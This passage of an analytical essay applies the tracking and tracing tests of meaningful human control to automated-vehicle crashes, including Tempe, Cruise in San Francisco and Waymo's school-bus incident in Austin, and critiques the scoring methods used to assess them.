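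However, this reading makes it harder to use tracking to decide who is responsible. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are "agent-neutral", meaning they apply equally to everyone. On these theories, if slowing down would prevent an injury, that is as much a reason for the designer and the legislator as for the driver. Finding that a car tracked this reason would not identify any one of them as the person in control.

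Veluwenkamp offers the defenders three possible responses. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification for the theory. He prefers the third option, in which tracking shows only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone identifies who is responsible. A reviewer loses little by adopting this option, because whether the car behaved as it should is a separate question from who must answer for it.

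An example in the 2018 paper makes this separation more attractive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon passes both tests because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same logic, a delivery firm's vans would pass the tracking test if the owner had set them to overtake dangerously close to cyclists to save time. That result makes it easy to blame the owner, but a reviewer might mistake it for evidence that the vans were safe. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the vans fail the test because they do not respond to the cyclists' safety, and responsibility still traces to the owner.

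### Whether alignment with reasons is control

Controlling something usually means being able to make it do one thing instead of another. Santoni de Sio and colleagues base control mainly on how well a system's behaviour aligns with people's reasons and changes with them. A critic could reply that when a driverless car stops for a woman at a crossing, it responds to her intention to cross, but hardly anyone would say she controls the car.

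The defenders deliberately broadened the meaning of control. A fully driverless car does not need anyone to have operational control, so if the theory required it, every such car would fail, however well its designers and regulators had done their work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also point out that bus passengers carry out their plan to get somewhere without choosing the route or speed. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the theory "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory", and connect it with older debates about how a society controls its technology.

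They could add that the woman at the crossing probably does not satisfy tracing, because she knows little about the car and is not responsible for its design. Yet they also allow several people to have different degrees of control by meeting different criteria, so she might still count as having a little control, which is an awkward use of the word. A reviewer can avoid the problem by recording separately whose reasons the car followed and who could have changed what it did.

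Two critics of the idea of responsibility gaps keep control closer to its usual meaning. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. They include meaningful human control among four ways to close such gaps, along with safety engineering, social control and building machines that are moral agents. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp again separates "epistemic responsibility gaps" from "control misalignments".

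### Whether a tracking failure is more than an unwanted outcome

A sceptic could argue that the tracking test only relabels crashes. Almost everyone wants to avoid a crash, so every crash would count as a tracking failure because the car did not respond to that reason.

Nozick's conditions provide an answer because they concern what the system would do in a range of circumstances, not just what happened once. Suppose a deer leaps from behind a hedge five metres in front of a car. The car immediately brakes as hard as its tyres allow but still hits the deer. The outcome is unwanted, but the car did respond to the reason to avoid the deer. Another car cannot detect deer but drives through a forest without meeting one, so it has a tracking failure without an unwanted outcome.

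The crash alone is therefore not enough evidence of a tracking failure. The reviewer has to name the reason the car should have responded to, then look for evidence of how the car would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. This evidence can come from the software's rules, simulations, track tests and similar crashes. For example, if the car would have braked for the same pedestrian at a marked crossing, the failure concerns people who cross elsewhere.

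The theory still does not specify how reliable a car must be to pass. A car that stops for 99% of pedestrians responds to their safety in most situations, but few people would accept it on a busy street. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) propose the more direct standard that a machine should expose people only to a morally acceptable level of risk. They say a machine that exceeds this level has a control gap, whether or not anyone was supposed to step in. Their standard could be easier to measure across a fleet, although someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. It is harder to apply to a single crash, because even a car with acceptable risk will occasionally hit someone.

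## Applying the tests to three crashes and scoring the result

In their 2020 review, Calvert and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing tests to three crashes, which they treated as representative of the partially automated cars then on the road. They concluded that neither the drivers nor the designers had meaningful control. Later official findings revised several details of the crashes, and in part of their argument the researchers infer a failure of control from the crash itself. Their conclusion still holds up well for Tempe and reasonably well for Florida, but there is too little evidence to support it for California.

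### The review and its verdict

The table shows what Calvert and colleagues recorded about each crash.

| | Florida, May 2016 | Tempe, March 2018 | California, May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collision** | Tesla hit a lorry's trailer on a rural highway | Uber's Volvo hit a pedestrian on an urban street | Tesla hit a parked police car on an urban street |
| **Harm** | Tesla driver died | Pedestrian died | Tesla driver had minor injuries |
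| **System's performance** | No warning or braking | Detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact; emergency braking disabled | Unknown |
| **Driver's state** | Unknown | Distracted | Unknown |
| **Driver's action** | None detected | Braked less than a second before impact | Unknown |
| **Probable cause** | Sensors did not detect the trailer | Disabled emergency braking and an inattentive driver | Possibly unclear road markings; unconfirmed |

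They used a preliminary NHTSA report and the Tesla owner's manual for the Florida crash, and the NTSB's preliminary report for the Tempe crash. The official report on the California crash was still pending, so they relied on police statements in stories by the Associated Press and the motoring website The Drive.

They began with operational control. In all three crashes the driving system was steering and controlling the speed. The drivers sat behind the wheel but did nothing that could immediately change the car's movement, and at least two of them had their hands off the wheel. They found no gap here, because the system had operational control and could pass it to the driver at any time.

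The tracking test gave a different result. Calvert and colleagues argued that morality, social expectations and the law all give a car reason to brake or swerve when it is about to hit something. None of the cars did so adequately, which meant that none had responded to those reasons, though the causes seemed to differ.

The tracing test requires someone who understood the system and recognised their own responsibility for it. It was unclear how well the drivers had been trained, and research on monitoring made it doubtful that they could judge the system's ability to react, or their own. The drivers should have realised that others might hold them responsible for a crash, but that satisfies only half of the test.

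Designers, by contrast, seem to know their cars' limits, since manufacturers state publicly that the cars cannot drive in all circumstances. However, many manufacturers have used such disclaimers to protect themselves from legal and moral consequences, so Calvert and colleagues concluded that designers only partly recognised their own responsibility. The researchers suggested that the tracing test might also apply to the authorities that approve vehicles, but did not assess any.

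In the summary table, drivers and designers fail both tests. According to the text, though, the cars might "in some sense" have passed the tracking test for their drivers. The proximity scale offers one way to reconcile these statements, because a car can follow its driver's proximal reasons and still not follow her plan to arrive safely. A reviewer should therefore record which reasons the car followed and which it did not, instead of a single "yes" or "no".

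### What later findings change

The NTSB's final report on Tempe contradicts the entry for the operator's action. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and did not brake until after it. Calvert and colleagues also called the system's error a false positive, saying it detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, but dismissed her as an anomaly. But a false positive is a response to a hazard that isn't there. Uber's system repeatedly changed its classification of a real person and predicted her path wrongly.

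Those corrections barely affect the verdict, but the final report also contains better evidence about Uber. Calvert and colleagues based their case against designers on manufacturers' disclaimers, and the only one they cited was Tesla's manual. Uber's operator was an employee, not a customer who had accepted a disclaimer. The NTSB's criticism of how Uber managed safety does not establish what each engineer or manager felt responsible for, but it is much better evidence of a tracing failure than another company's manual.

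The NTSB had already published its final report on the Florida crash in September 2017. It attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on the automation. It added that the design of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had allowed the Tesla driver to disengage from driving for long periods. Calvert and colleagues listed his state as unknown. They also wrote that an impaired sensor seemed to have caused problems, although in their table they described the system as working as designed. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path.

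The Florida findings strengthen the case for a control gap because the car could not handle the situation and its design made inattention more likely. They also cover the lorry driver, whom Calvert and colleagues left out because they tested only the Tesla, its driver and its designers. A person can help cause a crash even if they were never supposed to have control of the automated car.

The California crash remains the weakest case. NHTSA later included it in a defect investigation of Tesla crashes at emergency scenes, opened in 2021, but that investigation concerned the whole fleet more than any one driver. The 2020 entries alone do not show how the system performed, whether the driver was paying attention or what the driver did, so the appropriate result for both tests is "unknown".

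Calvert and colleagues also classified Uber's test car as Level 2. But SAE International classifies a prototype by the level its designers intend it to reach, even while a test driver must supervise it, and Uber had designed its system to handle the whole route. The operator's task was much like that of a Level 2 driver, so research on monitoring still applies to her. Uber, though, selected, trained and supervised its operators, and could have put a second person in the car. A carmaker has far less influence over its customers. A reviewer who treats the Uber as a Level 2 car might overlook the company's decisions as an employer.

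The review also says the manufacturers were very clear about the operating domains of their cars. The passages it quotes tell drivers to stay attentive and be ready to act, but do not list the roads, speeds or weather the systems were designed for. They establish who had the duty to intervene, but not whether each car was inside its operating domain.

Calvert and colleagues acknowledged that the vast majority of crashes involving automated vehicles happened below 10 mph and caused little or no damage. The three they chose were serious and widely publicised, and in all three the driver failed to intervene in time. A sample of crashes could not include cases in which the driver prevented one. They still extended their conclusion to Levels 1 to 3, arguing that the arrangement between driver and car is the same. The conclusion may be right for Level 2, but its support comes from research into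 monitoring, not from the three crashes.

### Whether a crash proves that a test failed

Calvert and colleagues inferred the tracking failures mainly from what happened. They reasoned that a car should brake for an obstacle, and that these cars did not track the reasons for braking because they did not brake adequately. By that reasoning, a car that hits a deer after braking as hard as its tyres allow might also count as a tracking failure. They concede that a crash need not indicate a loss of control, though investigators can often trace a crash back to a control gap. Their argument includes no way to tell which crashes involve a loss of control and which do not.

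One way to check whether a failure depends on the outcome is to imagine that the crash did not happen. If Herzberg had stepped back at the last moment, Uber's software would still have been unable to anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the tracking failure does not depend on her death. If the lorry in Florida had cleared the road in time, Autopilot would still not have been designed to identify crossing traffic. In California, nobody had confirmed why the car failed to avoid the police car, so a reviewer cannot say how it would have behaved if the circumstances had been slightly different.

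Calvert and colleagues make a similar inference about the drivers, concluding that their capacity to monitor was insufficient because none of them took suitable evasive action. This does not follow, because people sometimes fail to do things they can do. The driver who films his car approaching a queue of traffic, for example, does not brake, although he easily could. They also support the claim with research on vigilance, which is better evidence about drivers in general but does not show what these three could have done.

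According to the Tempe timeline, an attentive operator would have had time to respond. If there was a control gap, it came from relying on one person to stay attentive while repeating the same route with little supervision. The review can't distinguish a lack of time from a lack of attention because it treats slow reactions and lost attention as a single weakness of human drivers.

### Scoring tracing from 0 to 5

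A yes-or-no verdict does not show how badly a system failed the tracing test, or why. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, proposed following the chain of control through the parts of the car and the people involved. The group's scoring table, which it calls an "evaluation cascade", comes from this line of work. Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain how it works. The reviewer gives everyone involved a score from 0 to 5 on each of four aspects:

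- **A. Operational control:** how far they exert it.
- **B. Human involvement:** how far a human is involved.
- **C. Understanding and use:** how well they understand the system and can use it.
- **D. Moral awareness:** how well they understand their moral responsibility for the system.

For each aspect, the reviewer takes the best score that any person achieved, then works down the list and replaces each score with the lowest so far. In the group's own example, a car that either a person or the driving system can control, the best scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2. These scores never rise, so the replacement step leaves them unchanged, and the car scores 2 out of 5 for tracing. The score drops from 4 to 2 at C, which shows that the problem starts with understanding.

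The final result is the lowest of the four best scores, so the order of the aspects affects only where the fall appears.

The example leaves unclear whether the driving system can score or only people can. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that each aspect takes the highest score among the human agents, but they describe the 5 and the 4 as scores for the driving system. This matters most for A, operational control. If only people could score on A, a driverless car would get 0 there and fail overall, even though under the theory, meaningful human control does not require a person to have operational control. It makes more sense to let the system score on A, but it is harder to see how it could score on B, which concerns human involvement.

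The next table applies this reading to Tempe. The scores are an illustration, not part of the NTSB's findings or the Delft group's work.

| Aspect | Operator | Software engineers | Operations managers | Best score | Running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Operational control** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 (driving system) | 5 |
| **B. Human involvement** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **C. Understanding and use** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
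| **D. Moral awareness** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The engineers score 4 for understanding because they wrote the rules that delayed the braking and so presumably knew about the delay. The operator scores 2 because she knew the route well but did not keep up the monitoring that the system needed. Her job made it plain that she was responsible for the car, which supports a 3 for moral awareness despite the television programme on her phone. The engineers' and managers' scores of 2 for moral awareness are guesses based on the company's poor safety culture, because no one measured how responsible they felt.

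Tempe scores 3 out of 5 on this reading, but the result is fragile. If interviews showed that the engineers felt strongly responsible for the car's behaviour, their score for moral awareness and the total might both rise to 4. If the driving system could not be counted under A, the total would fall to 1. A reviewer should publish the individual scores with the reasons for them, and ideally ask a second person to score the case independently.

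A more basic problem with the 3 is that it combines the engineers' understanding with the operator's sense of responsibility, but tracing requires both in the same person. In the table, the scores for understanding and responsibility are 2 and 3 for the operator, 4 and 2 for the engineers, and 2 and 2 for the managers, so nobody scores above 2 on both.

An invented case with more extreme scores makes the problem clearer. An engineer scores 5 for understanding but 1 for moral awareness, because she knows exactly when the car fails but thinks crashes are the customer's problem. A driver scores 1 for understanding and 5 for moral awareness, because he feels entirely responsible for a car he does not understand. If A and B both score 5, the four best scores are all 5 and the car gets full marks, even though neither person scores above 1 on both understanding and moral awareness.

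The repair is to find the lower of each person's scores for C and D, and then take the highest of these results. If *u* is a person's score for understanding and *r* is their score for moral awareness, the two methods are:

- **Original table:** the lower of (highest *u*) and (highest *r*).
- **Repaired version:** the highest value of (the lower of *u* and *r*) for any one person.

The repaired version gives 1 for the invented case and 2 for Tempe. Its result can never be higher than the original's, because no person's lower score can exceed the highest score for either aspect. The original table can therefore overstate tracing but not understate it. If A or B is lower than the repaired result, it still limits the total.

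The repair still allows for people in a company sharing what they know. A well-informed engineer and a conscientious manager may together prevent a crash, but once the engineer has explained the danger, the manager's own score for understanding should rise. If the engineer has not explained it, the manager may feel responsible without knowing that there is anything to fix. Santoni de Sio and colleagues state that at least one agent must have both sufficient expertise and moral awareness. They also describe the table as a compressed concept that users can refine, so the repair fits its purpose.

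### Putting a number on tracking

The scoring table covers only tracing. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes a score for tracking, which rates how well a path the car might take serves the reasons of everyone it affects:

*S = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼFᵢⱼ*

Here *F* measures how well the path serves reason *j* of person *i*, *α* is the importance of that reason, and *w* is the importance of that person. The factor *B* lowers the score if the weights favour some people too heavily.

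Suppose a car can either brake for a pedestrian or continue at speed, and only two reasons matter. Braking scores 0.9 for the pedestrian's safety and 0.2 for the passenger's wish to arrive on time. Continuing scores 0 for safety and 1 for arriving on time. If both people have a weight of 0.5, braking scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.50, before the balance factor is applied. If the passenger's weight rises to 0.6 and the pedestrian's falls to 0.4, continuing scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.48.

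The balance factor cannot reverse that result. It can penalise a lopsided choice of weights, but it depends only on the weights, so it reduces the scores of both paths by the same proportion. A reviewer could use the formula to compare the path a car took with others that were available, and the scores would make disagreement about whose reasons count easier to see. They would not resolve that disagreement, because the choice of weights may determine which path scores best.

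### Interviews with Tesla users

Crash reports contain little about the trips on which a system worked. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined everyday use instead. It analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and the beta version of Full Self-Driving, excluding four conducted in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. They came from other research, so nobody had asked the drivers directly about meaningful human control.

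To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance. They rated each passage on whether the feature behaved as Tesla described and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. For blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance, more than 80% of passages were positive on both counts.

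Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver credited the car with stopping for a vehicle that he had not seen brake. Others said their cars braked for obstacles that did not exist or failed to react to debris on a motorway. Suryana and colleagues counted it as partial tracking when a feature met Tesla's expectations but not the driver's. For example, one car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles, which made the driver uneasy.

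They found no passage in which a feature failed to behave as described and the driver still viewed it positively. Both ratings came from the same driver's account, which limits what this finding shows. A driver who did not notice a fault could not report it and would have had no reason to feel unsafe.

To assess tracing, the researchers looked at whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to take corrective action and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned keeping only one hand on it. Nineteen agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility. These figures count only the people who mentioned a subject, so the other 80 did not necessarily reject responsibility.

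Drivers tended to be more alert with Full Self-Driving, which they trusted less, than with Autopilot on a motorway. One admitted that he no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Some rested a hand on the wheel or jiggled it just enough for the sensor to register. Suryana and colleagues concluded that the two systems did not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control, partly because drivers became less prepared to intervene as their confidence grew.

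The tracing criteria came from Tesla's instructions, which weakens this part of the study. Keeping both hands on the wheel counted as "knowledge", but it is closer to obedience. A driver could follow the rule without knowing that the car might miss a stationary lorry. The researchers also chose the driver as the accountable person because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. That accepts the division of duties that Calvert and colleagues had questioned in 2020. A fuller test would also involve asking Tesla's engineers what they knew and whether they felt answerable for it.

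The sample may be unusual too. The researchers recruited drivers through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the Full Self-Driving users partly on their safety scores. A reviewer can use the interviews to identify recurring problems, such as sun glare on a blind-spot camera, and then look for them in crash records, but cannot use the interviews to establish how often those problems occur.

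### A simulator experiment on feeling in control

Crash records also contain little information about how a driver and a driving system interact from moment to moment. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) studied this interaction with 24 drivers in a simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road and repeatedly overtook slower traffic. The drivers could steer but had no pedals. In each of eight automated trials, the system failed without alerting the driver and steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a collision.

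The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the system could both turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver felt the system's steering as a force. In traded control, a firm enough push on the wheel gave the driver full authority. The system gradually took over again once more than a second had passed since the driver stopped pushing.

Drivers reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, used less force and had more time left before a collision. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations. In both modes, the researchers timed the interval from the start of the system's manoeuvre to the driver's first detectable response. Part of the difference may come from how they detected that response. Under shared control they used the onset of a conflict between driver and system, and under traded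 control they used the transfer of authority. The drivers also knew that the system might fail, as in other simulator studies.

After each trial, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The more the driver and the system pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. George and colleagues had expected this. Drivers who reacted slowly felt more in control, though the researchers had expected them to feel less.

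The unexpected result is a reason not to rely on drivers' statements. A driver who tells investigators that they felt in full control may be sincere and still have reacted late. Records of steering force could be more useful, since they might show that a driver was steering against the system in the last seconds before a crash. One small experiment cannot establish how to interpret such records from real roads, and George and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence for the method. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft.

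The experiment measured how drivers perceived their control, not whether a system passes the tracking and tracing tests. A driver can feel responsible for a car without understanding its limits. The study also left out designers and managers, whose knowledge and decisions matter as much to tracing as the driver's feelings.

### What the tests add to ordinary accident analysis

Safety researchers already have methods for looking beyond the last person who could have prevented an accident. One is AcciMap, which the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s. It arranges the causes of an accident in layers, from governments and regulators at the top, through company management, to the people, equipment and surroundings at the scene. Lines between the layers show how a decision in one layer contributed to an event in another.

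In a diagram of the Tempe crash, Arizona's limited oversight of automated-vehicle testing would go near the top, because the NTSB listed it as a contributing factor. Uber's decision to merge two operators' jobs into one would go in the management layer. A line would lead from that decision to the operator who was alone in the car, and then to her long glances at her phone. The Delft review has no equivalent diagram. It treats drivers and designers as two groups, and someone who read only its verdict would not learn that Uber had removed the second operator.

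STAMP, which Nancy Leveson of MIT introduced in 2004, treats accidents as failures to enforce the limits that keep a system safe. An analyst diagrams the people and machines that control one another, including the instructions that pass down and the feedback that comes back. The analyst then looks for missing or mistimed instructions, missing feedback and mistaken beliefs about the state of the system.

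In Tempe, supervisors could discipline operators for using phones, but they rarely looked at the recordings that would have revealed phone use. The operator could take over from the driving system, but the system did not warn her when it began to delay braking. STAMP would identify both as broken feedback loops. STAMP therefore covers much of the appeal of meaningful human control, including the ideas that people far from the road can have control and that a formal duty is worthless without the means to carry it out.

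The one-second braking delay shows what each approach contributes. An AcciMap would link it to Uber's concern about false alarms and to the severity of the impact. A STAMP analysis would describe it as a braking command that came too late, with no feedback to the operator. For the tracking test, an analyst would ask whose reasons the delay served, and whether Uber's wish to avoid violent manoeuvres should have outweighed the safety of a person in the road. For the tracing test, the analyst would ask whether anyone who knew about the delay also considered themselves responsible for its effects.

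An analyst could fit some of those questions into a STAMP diagram, which can list each person's safety duties and what they believed about the system. But STAMP starts from the safety limits and is designed to avoid assigning blame. The tests from Delft explicitly include two questions that STAMP's users need not ask: whether a manager accepted moral responsibility, and whether the same person both accepted it and had the necessary knowledge.

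The tests are much less helpful for finding causes. An AcciMap or a STAMP diagram can point to fixes such as restoring the second operator, reviewing the company's recordings and changing the software, but a result of "Tracing: no" does not identify any of these. For Tempe, it is best to map the causes first and then apply the tests to the decisions on the map. Investigators can then ask, for example, whether the engineers who approved the delay and the managers who left one operator alone in the car felt answerable for those choices.

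## Crashes of cars with nobody at the wheel

When a car has no driver, a reviewer can't ask whether the driver had time to brake, but there can still be a control gap. The person expected to step in may be a remote employee watching a screen, or a manager who could have taken the fleet off the road before the crash. If the company assigned nobody to step in, the reviewer looks at the people who decided that the car could operate without human help.

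### Who controls a driverless car

Control of a driverless car is spread over people who work at very different speeds.

| Who | What they control | How soon it takes effect | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | The rules the car follows, such as what to do after a collision | Days to months | Recall filings, software records |
| Fleet managers | Where and when the cars run, and whether to withdraw them | Hours to days | Internal messages, permit files |
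| Remote assistance | Answers to the car's questions, suggested routes | Seconds to minutes | Logs of prompts and replies, video |
| Driving system | Steering and braking | Fractions of a second | Vehicle data |

Fleet managers can close a gap before the designers have a fix. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While engineers worked on a remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Every affected car had both changes by 20 April, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. A reviewer of a later flood crash would therefore examine the weather limits as well as the software.

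A passenger in Tesla's Cybercab has no means of taking over, so a crash review can begin with the designers, managers and remote staff. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September. A day later, NHTSA began investigating whether the car, which has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedals, complied with federal rules. The investigation concerned the car's equipment, not a crash.

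### What remote staff can and cannot do

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, such as whether a lane is closed or how to get around an obstacle, while the driving system keeps operational control. Remote driving means that someone outside the car steers and brakes it. A reviewer should establish which of the two the company used.

Remote assistance is too slow to work as an emergency brake. The system has to detect that it needs help, a connection has to open, and the agent has to understand the scene. In the San Francisco crash described below, staff connected within five seconds of the impact. That is quick for a person in another state, but a car travelling at 25 mph covers about 56 metres in five seconds. Remote staff can therefore help when the car can stop and wait for them, but not when someone runs into the road.

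Staff also see only what the car sends. After the San Francisco crash, the first clip they received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A 14-second clip arrived about three minutes later, but it also ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The full recording, from nine cameras, became available only after almost five hours. Staff also had a slightly delayed live feed, but Fortune (2024) reported that investigators never established exactly what the staff saw.

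For a driverless car, the reviewer replaces the entries for gaze and hands with the images the remote agent saw, how old they were, the exact wording of the car's question and the answers available. What the car would have done without an answer also matters, because a car that stays put until someone replies gives the agent time to think, while one that moves anyway may crash before the agent can respond.

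### San Francisco: the car that drove on

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, cautioned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The table relies mainly on the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which is based on the two reports. Time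 zero is the Cruise car's first contact with the woman.

| Seconds | Pedestrian | Cruise car | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | Crosses the Cruise car's lane | Speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph | Not connected |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | Travelling at 17.6 mph | Not connected |
| −0.78 | Lands 21.5 feet ahead of the Cruise car | Travelling at 18.4 mph, not braking | Not connected |
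| −0.25 | In the car's path | Begins to command braking and steering | Not connected |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | Travelling at 18.6 mph; registers a side impact | Not connected |
| 1.78 | Under the car | Stops | Connection time uncertain |
| 1.83 | Under the car | Moves off again | Connection time uncertain |
| By 5.0 | Under the car | Pulling over | Connected to video and audio |
| 5.8 | Under the car | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop | Connected |
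| 8.8 | Pinned under the rear of the car | Comes to rest | Connected |

The investigators' findings leave room for disagreement about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites a passage in the body of the same analysis to argue that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking about 0.6 seconds before it would hit her in order to stop in time, and she was in the lane for 0.78 seconds. The system would have had less than 0.2 seconds to respond, which is perhaps possible for a computer but not for a person.

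The car had a better opportunity several seconds earlier. It accelerated towards the crosswalk while the woman was still in its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for pedestrians in crosswalks. The system also predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

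#### What the car inferred

The car moved off again because it classified the collision as a side impact. Just before contact, its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the system located her beside the car instead of in front of it. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over in the outermost lane after this kind of side impact.

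The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car set off again after standing still for about a twentieth of a second. Cameras recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but after the impact the system never recognized them as part of a person. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

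Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating.

#### What remote staff could do

Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging from starting. If they connected five seconds after the impact, they had at most 3.8 seconds before the car stopped, and the video delay would have shortened that further. One agent later told a Cruise interviewer that the car was "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the agents to verify their accounts.

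The gap in human control was the rule that let the car move without waiting for remote staff. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their approval to move, and that a safety operator in the car could also have prevented the dragging. He suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic might have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a few minutes, a minor disruption after a collision with what might be a person.

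The driverless car fails the tracking test because it did not respond to the possibility that someone was trapped beneath it. The outcome would have been better if the Nissan had thrown the woman clear, but the same rules could still have made the driverless car move forward after it misjudged where a person was.

Tracing, which requires one person to have both understanding and a sense of responsibility, is harder to judge. Both investigations excluded Cruise's safety processes, so they offer little evidence of what the engineers knew or felt responsible for before the crash. By the following afternoon, senior managers understood the danger. Engineers had told them that the car dragged the woman and had asked whether to ground the fleet. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge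 case". They had the knowledge and the power to act, but treating the problem as rare is weak evidence that they accepted responsibility for it.

#### What Cruise told regulators

News of the dragging spread slowly within Cruise. The company initially rated the crash as minor, based on information from remote assistance. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had looked at remote assistance data told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met state and federal regulators later that day.

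Before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA had asked whether the driving system or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. At the meeting, Cruise tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. It did the same with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. According to Quinn Emanuel, poor internet connections probably kept regulators from seeing the video properly. Cruise did discuss the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies that day, and NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting.

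In its notes for the NHTSA meeting, Cruise also proposed a misleading explanation, that the car moved because remote assistance staff had described the crash as a minor collision, for which pulling over was allowed. But the car had already moved off when staff connected.

Cruise's written one-day and ten-day notices to NHTSA both omitted the dragging. Cruise included it only in its 30-day report of 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles. By then, the California department had suspended the company's permits. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees had deliberately misled regulators, but it relied on Cruise's staff and documents and did not interview the regulators.

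A reviewer with only the first two notices would have concluded that another driver caused the crash and that the Cruise car then stopped. The clearest evidence of a control gap was in the seven seconds that Cruise left out. Reviewers of driverless car crashes should therefore ask for vehicle data that continues until the car has stopped for the last time and the company has secured the car.

### Austin: a wrong answer from a person

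The Waymo incident in Austin shows the reverse problem, since the car waited for a person, who was wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required other drivers to stop.

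An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The car's software had correctly stopped for the bus, but the tracking test applies to the people and machines together, and together they failed it. The extended stop arms were a good reason to wait, whatever the agent believed. Once the agent had answered, the car acted on the agent's mistaken belief instead. Veluwenkamp had this kind of case in mind when he distinguished normative from motivating reasons.

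It is not known whether the agent could have answered correctly. If clear, current images showed the lights and stop arms, a capable person made a mistake. If the images were blurred, late or taken from a poor angle, Waymo had given the agent a task they could not reliably do, which is a control gap. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either question.

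Waymo could have made an agent's wrong answer less dangerous, for example by requiring a second opinion before a stationary car passed something that might be a school bus. That would sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked bus, but the agent's error alone could no longer send the car past children.

#### The recall and the violations that followed

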